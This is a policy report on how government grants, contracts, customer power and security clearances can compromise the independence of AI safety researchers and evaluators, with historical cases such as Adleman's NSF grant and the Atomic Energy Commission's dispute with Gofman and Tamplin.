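# State Capture of Independent AI Safety Researchers and Organizations

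## What state capture means and who is involved

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many researchers work for the companies that build these systems, and some work for governments. Others work at universities and nonprofit organisations, where they can in principle contradict both companies and governments. Governments have relied more on these outside experts since about 2023, as officials came to worry that AI models could help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. In this report, state capture means that a tie to government leaves such experts unable to act or speak against the interests of the agency they deal with. Those interests may be quite ordinary, such as keeping a hacking method secret or avoiding the news that the agency's own tests missed something.

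### Older meanings of capture

In this report, "state capture" means an arm of the state taking away the independence of outside experts. Political scientists usually use the term for private interests capturing the state. Around 2000 the World Bank economists Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann used it for firms in post-communist countries that paid officials to shape laws in their favour. South Africans later applied it to the hold that the Gupta family's businesses had over ministers and state companies under President Jacob Zuma.

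Regulatory capture is a narrower idea, in which a public body that should control an industry ends up serving it. George Stigler gave the classic account in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. The state can do things no firm can, such as barring newcomers from a trade or fixing prices. Each firm in an industry can gain a lot from those powers, while each consumer loses too little to organise against them. So the industry organises, offers politicians votes and money, and gets the rules it wants. Stigler's evidence included American limits on truck weights, which were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks.

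In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count regulation as captured only if it repeatedly departs from the public interest in favour of the regulated industry, and only if the industry's own intent and action are the cause. They set this stricter definition because they thought scholars had become too quick to see capture wherever a rule happened to help an industry.

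Their caution applies to experts too. A researcher who takes an agency's money and then agrees with the agency may sincerely agree, so the funding alone is weak evidence of capture. The requirement of intent fits experts less well, because a secrecy rule can silence a researcher even if no official intended it to. Stigler's point about numbers also applies, since an agency cares a great deal about what a few experts say of its work, while the public that would benefit from their candour is large and mostly unaware of the issue. Experts may also be in a weaker position than Stigler's politicians, who could look for support elsewhere, because a researcher who displeases the only agency that holds a certain secret cannot get it from anyone else.

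### Cooperation, coercion and dependence on companies

A tie to government is cooperation as long as the expert could oppose the agency and keep working. A university group that reviews an agency's test and publishes the flaws it finds has cooperated with the agency, even if the agency paid for the review. Coercion doesn't require a tie, since a subpoena or a criminal statute binds people who have never dealt with the government. Capture works through a relationship that the expert entered willingly and now has reasons to keep. Capture and coercion are harder to distinguish when someone chooses to sign a secrecy agreement that the criminal law then enforces.

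AI companies put separate pressure on the same people, and most writing about independent evaluators (the people and bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) focuses on that pressure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the leading developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. It warns of both industry and ideological capture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. It argues that auditors should be free from "commercial or political influence". But the safeguards in its summary, such as waiting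 periods between industry and audit jobs and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, mostly address commercial influence. An evaluator could meet both of those requirements and still depend on a government ministry for its survival.

The two pressures can also combine. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics in the article feared that the centre's findings might be softened to suit the technology industry. If that happened, firms would have captured the state in the usual sense, and any outside expert who depended on the centre would be affected through that tie to the government.

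### The four freedoms

A captured expert and a persuaded one may say the same thing, so nobody can reliably detect capture from what an expert says. It is easier to ask what the expert is still free to do, which mostly involves four freedoms.

The freedom to choose the question lets a researcher study what she thinks matters, including the agency's own tools and mistakes. The freedom to reach the finding lets her choose the method and draw her own conclusion. An agency can erode this freedom without giving any instructions. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for regulators who absorb the outlook of people they mix with and admire, and experts can do the same. The freedom to publish covers timing and detail as well as permission, since a result is of little use if it appears two years late or without enough detail for others to check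 it. The freedom to leave means that she can end the relationship and still pay her staff and do her work.

All four concern what the agency has the power to do, whether or not it uses that power. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in the other's life. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies this idea to AI governance by asking whether the affected people can challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. By the same reasoning, an agency with an unlimited veto over a researcher's papers has taken away her freedom to publish, even if it has approved every paper so far. A long run of approvals is still evidence of how much the veto restricts her in practice.

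Suppose a ministry funds a university group for three years to study whether a model's safety training survives when users modify the model. The group proposed the topic and chooses its own methods. The ministry first sees each paper when it is published. The grant makes up a fifth of the group's budget, and the group can return the remaining money at any time. The group has all four freedoms, and would still have them if every paper pleased the minister.

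Suppose a small nonprofit has designed a study of whether AI models can find weaknesses in the controls of water-treatment plants, and asks a security agency for help. The agency supplies secret reports of real attacks. In return, it may strike any passage from the nonprofit's papers, even after the contract ends, with no deadline and no appeal. Within a year, the agency is paying most of the nonprofit's salaries. The nonprofit still picks its questions and reaches its own findings, but it can no longer publish freely and, in practice, can't afford to leave the arrangement.

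That nonprofit is captured on any finding that the agency dislikes. Losing one freedom in a limited way need not amount to capture. A researcher who agrees to withhold working attack code, but can still tell the public that the attack exists and how serious it is, has given up some freedom to publish but can still embarrass the agency. The freedom to leave probably matters most over time, because an expert who can leave can often bargain for the other three.

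### Who is involved

The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. It tries to judge whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. It lists 25 technical staff by name. Donations fund most of its work, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is among the donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. It names its donors without saying how much each gives, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on the British money.

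METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the members are less separate than they look, because many share board members or advisers and grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives heavily to work on AI risk. The criticism is about donors and industry, but it also bears on government ties, since an agency that wanted the field's goodwill would have fairly few people to win over. University researchers are more scattered. They rely on grants for salaries and computing, and often on whatever model access companies offer the public.

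The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government has backed it with £360 million in total, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Because UK AISI is part of the state, this report does not count its staff as independent experts, but it does fund and work with outside researchers.

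The American counterpart is much smaller. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. The Associated Press reported that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. The think tank IFP put the budget for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million by adding a share of a federal loan, and noted that the White House had requested $27 million for 2027. It estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has assigned to it. The centre's budget would be $850 million if the United States spent the same fraction of its national budget on it as Britain spends on UK AISI.

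The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American government systems, and it keeps its budget and headcount secret. In June 2026, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave it a formal role in judging AI models. The order directs officials to develop a secret test of models' hacking ability and has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that the developers and the government select together. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objected that one agency both sets the standard and applies it, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposed bringing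 in research centres that already work under contract to the Defense Department, partly because their contracts restrict outside work and so keep them from relying on developers' money. However, this would also tie the assessors more closely to the state.

All of these bodies depend on the AI companies for access to unreleased models. This includes the NSA under the June order, which creates a voluntary scheme and cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Rost points out that no statute created UK AISI, that it cannot block a release, and that a company can stop cooperating at any time without anyone having to tell Parliament. The extent of the access is also unclear. UK AISI describes privileged access to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained.

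Nonprofits negotiate their own access with AI companies. Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October 2026, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors the following month. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. A nonprofit that has good access of its own has less need for a government's help in getting it. Trusted-partner status could make nonprofits more dependent on government if early access to the strongest models came to require official approval, though the order describes the partners' role as protecting critical infrastructure and does not mention safety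 researchers.

### Why the two sides work together

Agencies want outsiders because they have too few experts of their own. IFP explains that companies keep much of what they know about advanced AI secret from competitors, and that the rest circulates among specialists and seldom reaches officials. The consequences showed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a jump in hacking ability. The White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

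Low government pay makes it hard to fix the shortage by hiring. UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. IFP based its American estimate on a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and expected senior researchers to cost more. Borrowing people is easier, and NIST, the standards institute that houses the American centre, offered AI experts guest-researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs in its appeal *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

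One attraction for the outsiders is information they cannot get anywhere else. A researcher who wants to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon needs to know which steps cause real attempts to fail, and governments classify part of that knowledge, which legally restricts it to approved people. The United States grades classified information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much officials expect its release to harm national security. To see it, a person normally needs a security clearance, a specific need to know, and a signed promise not to disclose it. The promise still applies after the job ends, and the government decides when the information may be released. An expert who changes her mind after reading a classified report may therefore be unable to tell colleagues why, which leaves them unable to check whether the change was justified.

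Access to models and to decisions also attracts researchers. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. A researcher who wants to prevent a disaster may value a partner with that access and influence more than another published paper.

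Governments can also offer money and computing power. UK AISI has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend, but a single award can decide whether a university group or a young nonprofit keeps its staff.

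## Grants, contracts and the threat of losing them

An agency that funds research can influence it at several points, from the wording of the call for proposals to the decision on renewal, without telling researchers what to conclude. The clearest example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It began with £15 million. By February 2026 it had about £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

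Only part of the fund is public money. The funders include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, several investment funds, and the technology companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, saying that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas from outside the leading companies. The government gave no figures for the other contributions in its announcement, so it is hard to tell how much of the fund comes from taxpayers.

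### From the call to the last payment

The funder starts by choosing the topics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* set two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try in the first place. Both questions are broad, and UK AISI also welcomed other ideas. Each application had to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (roughly, whether anyone could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. Under actionability, applicants had to consider how their research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". This is not censorship, but neither question calls for research into whether UK AISI's own tests miss dangers. A researcher who wanted to study that would have to persuade the institute to pay for criticism of itself.

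UK AISI also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists among the conditions that the research should fit the institute's remit and would not happen without the grant. The second condition stops taxpayers from paying for work that someone else would have funded, but also favours projects with no other support.

More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, UK AISI shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60, or about one in thirteen, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Under the rules in the institute's *Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback. About 700 teams therefore had to guess why their proposals were rejected, and a team that guesses wrong may abandon a topic that no official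 objected to.

Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks with a "research sponsor" from UK AISI, who advised on scope, methods, risks and budget. The sponsor does not sit on the panel that assesses the final proposal, so officials do not assess work they helped write. After the award, the sponsor typically holds monthly calls with the team. A good sponsor will improve a project, and many researchers would welcome the help. But the final proposal is partly the institute's work, and neither side may be able to say afterwards which ideas the researcher dropped to please the sponsor.

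Grant winners funded by the British government sign the standard *Grant Funding Agreement* of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent ministry of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They cannot negotiate its terms, according to AISI's *How to apply* page, though other funders in the coalition may use different terms. DSIT can change the amount of the grant or the scope of the work with reasonable written notice, but researchers need DSIT's agreement to change the work. DSIT reviews each grant monthly and can then redefine the targets, reduce the money or end the grant. Researchers must tell DSIT before adding another funder to the project, and DSIT can refuse at its sole discretion. A group that cannot bring in other funders will struggle to continue the project if DSIT ends the grant.

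DSIT pays monthly in arrears, once the researcher has covered the month's costs and reported progress against milestones. Suppose a team spends £50,000 a month from the start of January. It claims for January in mid-February, and DSIT then has 30 days from approving the claim to pay. If the money arrives in mid-March, the team has already spent £125,000 of its own. A university can cover that, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. The wait would be longer if an official found a milestone incomplete. UK AISI will consider one payment in advance in exceptional cases. The arrangement protects public money, but it also gives researchers a reason to promise only milestones they are sure to reach, which are few in exploratory research.

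Under the most troubling term, a grantee defaults if one of its directors or employees "brings the Authority into disrepute", the Authority being DSIT. DSIT may then suspend payments, end the grant or demand back everything it has paid, although it must first allow time to fix any problem that it considers fixable. The agreement's procedure for settling disputes excludes those about withholding funds or ending the grant. It is unclear whether a paper showing that UK AISI's tests had missed a dangerous ability would bring DSIT into disrepute. The clause was probably written with fraud and scandal in mind, and similar wording is common in British government grants. There is no public sign that DSIT has used it against a critic. A grantee's lawyer could argue that honest criticism does not count, but a cautious finance director might prefer to avoid the risk.

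The terms on publication are much better. The agreement does not require grantees to get DSIT's approval for papers. Grantees own what they produce, while the government gets a permanent licence to use and publish it. They can charge DSIT for the cost of publishing and publicising their results and of giving evidence to parliamentary committees, but they may not spend the grant on lobbying. They must keep DSIT's confidential information secret and credit DSIT in public. Other funders may be stricter. When applicants asked about limits on publication in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute replied that these would depend on the project and the source of the money, and told them to check with the funder before releasing results. A contract that promised the right to publish would protect researchers better than one that omits a veto, but researchers on DSIT's standard terms are mostly free to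 publish.

The last step is renewal, when the researcher knows who will read the next application and has staff to lose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, so some grantees would need to think about their next grant almost as soon as they had hired people. In February 2026 the government said that a second round of the *Alignment Project* would open that summer. By August the project's website carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. The notice gave no reason, and there is no evidence that anyone's findings had displeased officials. Even so, a team that had planned on the second round would have lost the income it expected.

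### How long a nonprofit can last

Either side can end a DSIT grant with 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks. DSIT's covering letter sets this period in place of the three months in the standard text. Termination would probably be harder on the researcher, who might lose a salary, than on DSIT, which would lose one project among many.

How serious the threat is depends mainly on how much of the budget the agency pays and how much the organization has in reserve. If a nonprofit that spends $500,000 a month and has $2 million in reserve lost an agency that paid half its costs, it would be short $250,000 a month and its reserve would last 8 months. If the agency paid only a fifth, the gap would be $100,000 a month and the reserve would last 20 months.

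Eight months is not long to find new funding in this field. Nearly seven months passed between the opening of applications for the Alignment Project and the announcement of its first grants, and the winners were then paid in arrears. With 20 months, the nonprofit could fail in one funding round and try again. It could also cut its spending, but in a research organisation most cuts mean dismissing staff, and those with the best offers elsewhere tend to leave first. A demand for repayment would be far worse than a withdrawal of funding. If the agency that paid half the budget asked for a year's money back, the nonprofit would owe $3 million, which it could not pay.

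METR avoids this kind of dependence on AI companies by refusing their money. It was once open to gifts from some of their employees, but its *Why donate?* page now rules out gifts made or directed by employees of the leading companies. Gifts through its online donation service arrive in batches and without restrictions, so those donors cannot attach milestones or ask for a change of scope. Refusing company money makes recruiting harder, since the companies could pay the same people far more.

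The rule does not cover governments, and METR accepts money from UK AISI and the EU's AI Office. By the arithmetic above, this funding matters little as long as each pays only a small share of METR's budget.

### Leonard Adleman's grant

A dispute in American cryptography shows why it matters which agency pays. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method, was renewing a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. Since 1977 the NSF had been sending cryptography proposals to the National Security Agency (NSA) for comment, on the understanding that it would ignore objections given without reasons. That summer the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected to proposals from Adleman and his co-inventor Ronald Rivest. Inman wrote that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that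 both men ask the NSA for money, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the NSF told Adleman it would support his work on number theory and chip design but not on cryptography. Inman then telephoned Adleman and offered to have the NSA fund the cryptography. The offer followed the NSF's ordinary practice of stepping aside if another agency wanted to pay for a proposal. But the NSA, unlike the NSF, could classify research, so Adleman could have kept his topic and his funding and still lost the right to publish.

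The New York Times put the story on its front page in August 1980. In December the NSF approved Adleman's proposal after all, with a new condition. He had to let the NSF review any result that might need classification, and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording. MIT had its own policy on cryptographic research and already sent its papers to the NSA at the same time as to other specialists. After negotiation the NSF changed the condition, and Rivest got a grant in September 1981.

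Adleman did not have to rely on the NSA for funding, because the NSF could still pay. But in July 1981 an NSF advisory panel warned that the foundation's limited budget might soon let the NSA dominate the field, and it recommended bringing in the Department of Commerce as another funder. The NSA made the first award from its own programme of unclassified grants in the 1982 fiscal year. American AI safety researchers could face a similar imbalance, since the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has only about $10 million a year and a security agency could easily outspend it.

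### Gofman, Tamplin and the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it funded much of the research on the dangers of radiation. In 1963 it asked John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, to set up a programme on radiation and health at its laboratory in Livermore, California, where the biophysicist Arthur Tamplin joined him. In 1969 the two argued publicly that the legal limit on the public's exposure was far too high. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received the permitted dose, about 16,000 more people would die of cancer each year, and they soon doubled that estimate. They wanted the government to cut the limit to a tenth of its level.

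The commission disputed their estimates and replied that hardly anyone received a dose near the limit. Over the next few years, Tamplin lost most of his staff and Gofman's research funding at Livermore ended. Both men regarded this as retaliation, which officials denied. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that exposure at the permitted dose would likely cause about 6,000 deaths a year. This was well below Gofman and Tamplin's figures, but the committee agreed with them that the limit was higher than necessary.

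Congress broke up the commission in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate energy agency. Gofman and Tamplin had helped to discredit the old arrangement, but so had a long fight over reactor safety, and the oil crisis gave Congress other reasons to reorganise energy policy.

The two men were free to reach and publish their findings while on the commission's payroll, but much less free to continue the work afterwards. Outsiders also found it hard to judge the commission's motives, because some of the men's numbers were open to criticism, and a funder can always say that it is withdrawing support because the research is weak. That explanation would have been easier to believe from a funder with no stake in nuclear power.

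DSIT is in a milder version of the commission's position. It funds alignment research and promotes the AI industry. When it announced the first Alignment Project grants, ministers presented the research largely as a way to help people trust AI enough to adopt it. The department would not welcome a grantee's finding that people already trust AI systems too much. But DSIT does not license AI models, and it has far less control over AI safety research than the commission had over radiation research.

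### How far money moves research

Cases like these became known because somebody complained, so they are a poor guide to how often funding changes research. The economist Kyle Myers measured one part of the effect in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The US National Institutes of Health regularly set aside money for particular topics. Myers compared those topics with scientists' earlier publications to estimate how much money it took to draw them away from their usual subjects, and found that even a slight shift took a substantial amount.

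This suggests that agencies would struggle to redirect a whole field's researchers cheaply, but a funder can still change what the field studies by paying people who already work on the topics it prefers and letting the others run out of money. AI safety researchers may also be easier to redirect than the biomedical scientists Myers studied. Many are new to the field and have no settled topic, and the Alignment Project sought applicants from other disciplines. Changing direction usually means learning new methods and running different code, which probably costs less than re-equipping a biology laboratory.

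Myers's data cover only the choice of topic, so they cannot show whether scientists who win a grant later soften their conclusions or leave unwelcome results unpublished. Testing that would require comparing similar studies with different funders, and AI safety does not yet have many of those. The study therefore bears directly on only one of the four freedoms, the freedom to choose the question, and even there it suggests that most established researchers resist changing topics for funding.

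### Losing government business

Governments are also customers, and in 2026 the US Defense Department used that position against Anthropic. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

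On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a finding that allows the department to exclude a product from its systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court opinion that later upheld the decision.

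Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The ruling allowed the department to keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

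Any customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes, and an army has good reason to worry about software that might not carry out an order. But the California judge objected that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on the use of AI. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. Together they leave other companies unsure how much they can safely say about military uses of AI while they hold a government contract.

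In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A company that keeps its safety limits can lose its contracts to a rival that drops them. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. Gregory argued that the government's incentives were keeping the companies in this dilemma. Nonprofit evaluators could face it too. If several want the same agency's contract and one will accept a veto over its papers, the others may have to accept the veto or go without the work.

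Anthropic, a developer with many other customers, could afford to fight in two courts at once, but most independent researchers could not. The California ruling came almost six months after the designation. By then, the nonprofit that had lost half its income would have had enough money left for about two months.

### Public money and company money

Many researchers would reply that companies are the greater threat to their independence, and that public money is the obvious way to escape it. Medicine provides good evidence that company money matters. In a 2017 review for the research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions more often when the manufacturer had funded the study. AI companies are rich and control access to the models that safety researchers want to study. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026),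 Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control, and concluded that steady funding from outside the industry would do more for independent monitoring than any other structural change they identified.

The reply is right about companies, but that does not mean the money has to come from a government. Bollinger and colleagues thought that philanthropists could pay for such monitoring now. A government programme can also include company money. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all support the Alignment Project, so an organisation with METR's rules would have to check who funded a particular grant before accepting it.

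Public money also protects some researchers' independence better than others'. One Alignment Project grant went to a team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems. Both hold named professorships, so if DSIT withdrew its support, they would presumably keep their salaries and be able to publish whatever they liked about it. A young nonprofit that replaced a company's money with the same grant would be freer to criticise the company, but it could safely criticise DSIT only if it could pay its staff without the grant.

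## Security clearances and other controls on people

A security clearance, the approval needed to see classified information, is harder to give up than a grant. A researcher who gives up a grant owes the funder nothing more once she has settled her accounts. A clearance holder can resign whenever she likes, but she must keep the secrets for life, and after some jobs she must also keep showing the government what she writes.

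### How a clearance works

In the United States, a person can apply for a security clearance only if an agency, or an organisation that already does classified work, sponsors them for a particular job. Intelligence agencies start the clearance process only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* page. A nonprofit that wants to do classified work under contract also needs a facility clearance. Before granting one, officials examine whether foreign interests own, control or influence the organisation, so METR would probably have to explain its income from the British government and the EU.

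The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, which asks about her past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check police and credit records and interview people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work. Some intelligence agencies add a lie-detector test and a psychological examination.

Officials called adjudicators then judge the file against 13 guidelines, including allegiance, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, the handling of protected information and outside activities. They consider the whole record, so a foreign spouse or a large debt does not necessarily disqualify an applicant, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. No guideline makes ordinary criticism of government policy a ground for refusal, but adjudicators do consider foreign ties, and many AI researchers have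 relatives or co-authors abroad.

A first Top Secret clearance for contractors' staff now takes 243 days on average, according to DCSA figures published by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days. Officials used to report only the fastest 90% of cases, which made the wait look shorter. On that measure, the averages across government in late 2025 were 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026). All of these figures are approximate because GAO, the audit office of Congress, has found inaccuracies in the government's timing data.

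About 80% of workers start their jobs on a preliminary decision, before a final one is made, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting a job does not necessarily give them access to classified information.

These waits are long compared with the pace of AI releases. The executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before trusted partners receive it. If an agency sponsored a researcher for a Top Secret clearance on the first day, she would typically still be waiting seven months after the 30 days ended. An agency that wants outside help with a new model will therefore turn to people who already hold clearances, most of whom have worked for the government or its contractors.

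Before she sees any secrets, the researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement. If she breaks it, she can lose her clearance and her job, and the government can sue or prosecute her. Even after signing, she may see only what she needs to know for her task, and the officials who hold the information decide what that is. They might show her reports of real attacks on power grids so she can test whether a model could help with one, but withhold the agency's own tests of the same model. She would then base her finding on evidence the agency had selected, perhaps without knowing what was missing.

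### Duties that outlast the job

People with security clearances used to face a new investigation every five or ten years. The government has replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. The new system covers about 984,000 contractor staff.

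The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them, but other cases take longer. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors had complained to DCSA that it had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that an open alert could stop an employee from moving to a new contract or programme. An open alert could also keep a researcher from moving to a job that requires a clearance, even if nobody intended that.

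People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence, and former staff of agencies such as the CIA and the NSA, must submit their writing on related subjects for review before publication for the rest of their lives. The requirement can extend to outside consultants. Someone who has held only an ordinary Secret clearance usually has no such lifelong duty, although her contract may require review while she is working under it.

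The courts have backed these agreements firmly. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst who had served in Saigon, published a book about the city's fall without submitting it for review. The government did not argue in court that the book contained secrets, but Snepp had promised in writing "never" to reveal classified information, or unpublished information about the CIA, without permission. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court majority upheld an order that he submit future writing for review and made him hand over his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances. According to a later Justice Department brief, the majority thought that the government had a compelling interest in both secrecy and "the appearance of confidentiality". On that reasoning, an author can do harm by skipping the review even if the book reveals no secrets.

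Most AI safety researchers publish their papers for free, so losing the profits would cost them little. They would have more to fear from a court order like the one against Snepp, because a judge can fine or jail a person who disobeys it.

Five former officials challenged the prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the agencies did not tell them clearly what they had to submit, gave reviewers sweeping discretion, and lacked the safeguards that the law normally requires of censors. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2021) agreed with the trial judge that the rules were a reasonable way to protect sensitive information. According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, the court accepted that the five could sue because they had held back from writing, but it relied on Snepp's case to rule against them. Nine media organisations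 joined a brief asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that a ruling about one man's book could not justify today's much larger system, according to the Reporters Committee's *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)* page. The Supreme Court declined in May 2022.

Having to wait for review is awkward for anyone who writes about fast-moving technology. A former NSA analyst who joins a safety nonprofit may want to comment on a new model's hacking ability the week it comes out. If her comments touch on her old work, she has to wait for the NSA to read them first.

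### Contesting a refusal

A person who faces refusal or revocation of a clearance normally gets the reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal within the government. The courts offer little beyond that. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him because every job at the base required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

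In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether it was right to deny Egan a clearance. The majority wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance and that officials should "err, if they must, on the side of denials". Officials could refuse someone a clearance over matters outside that person's control, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

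The court based its decision in *Egan* on what Congress had intended in a law about federal employment. Fisher (2009) complained in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, that officials and scholars had since used the decision to claim broad and even unchecked presidential power over national security. Courts still rely on it to reject many legal claims. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on it in ruling against a former Homeland Security employee who said the department had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

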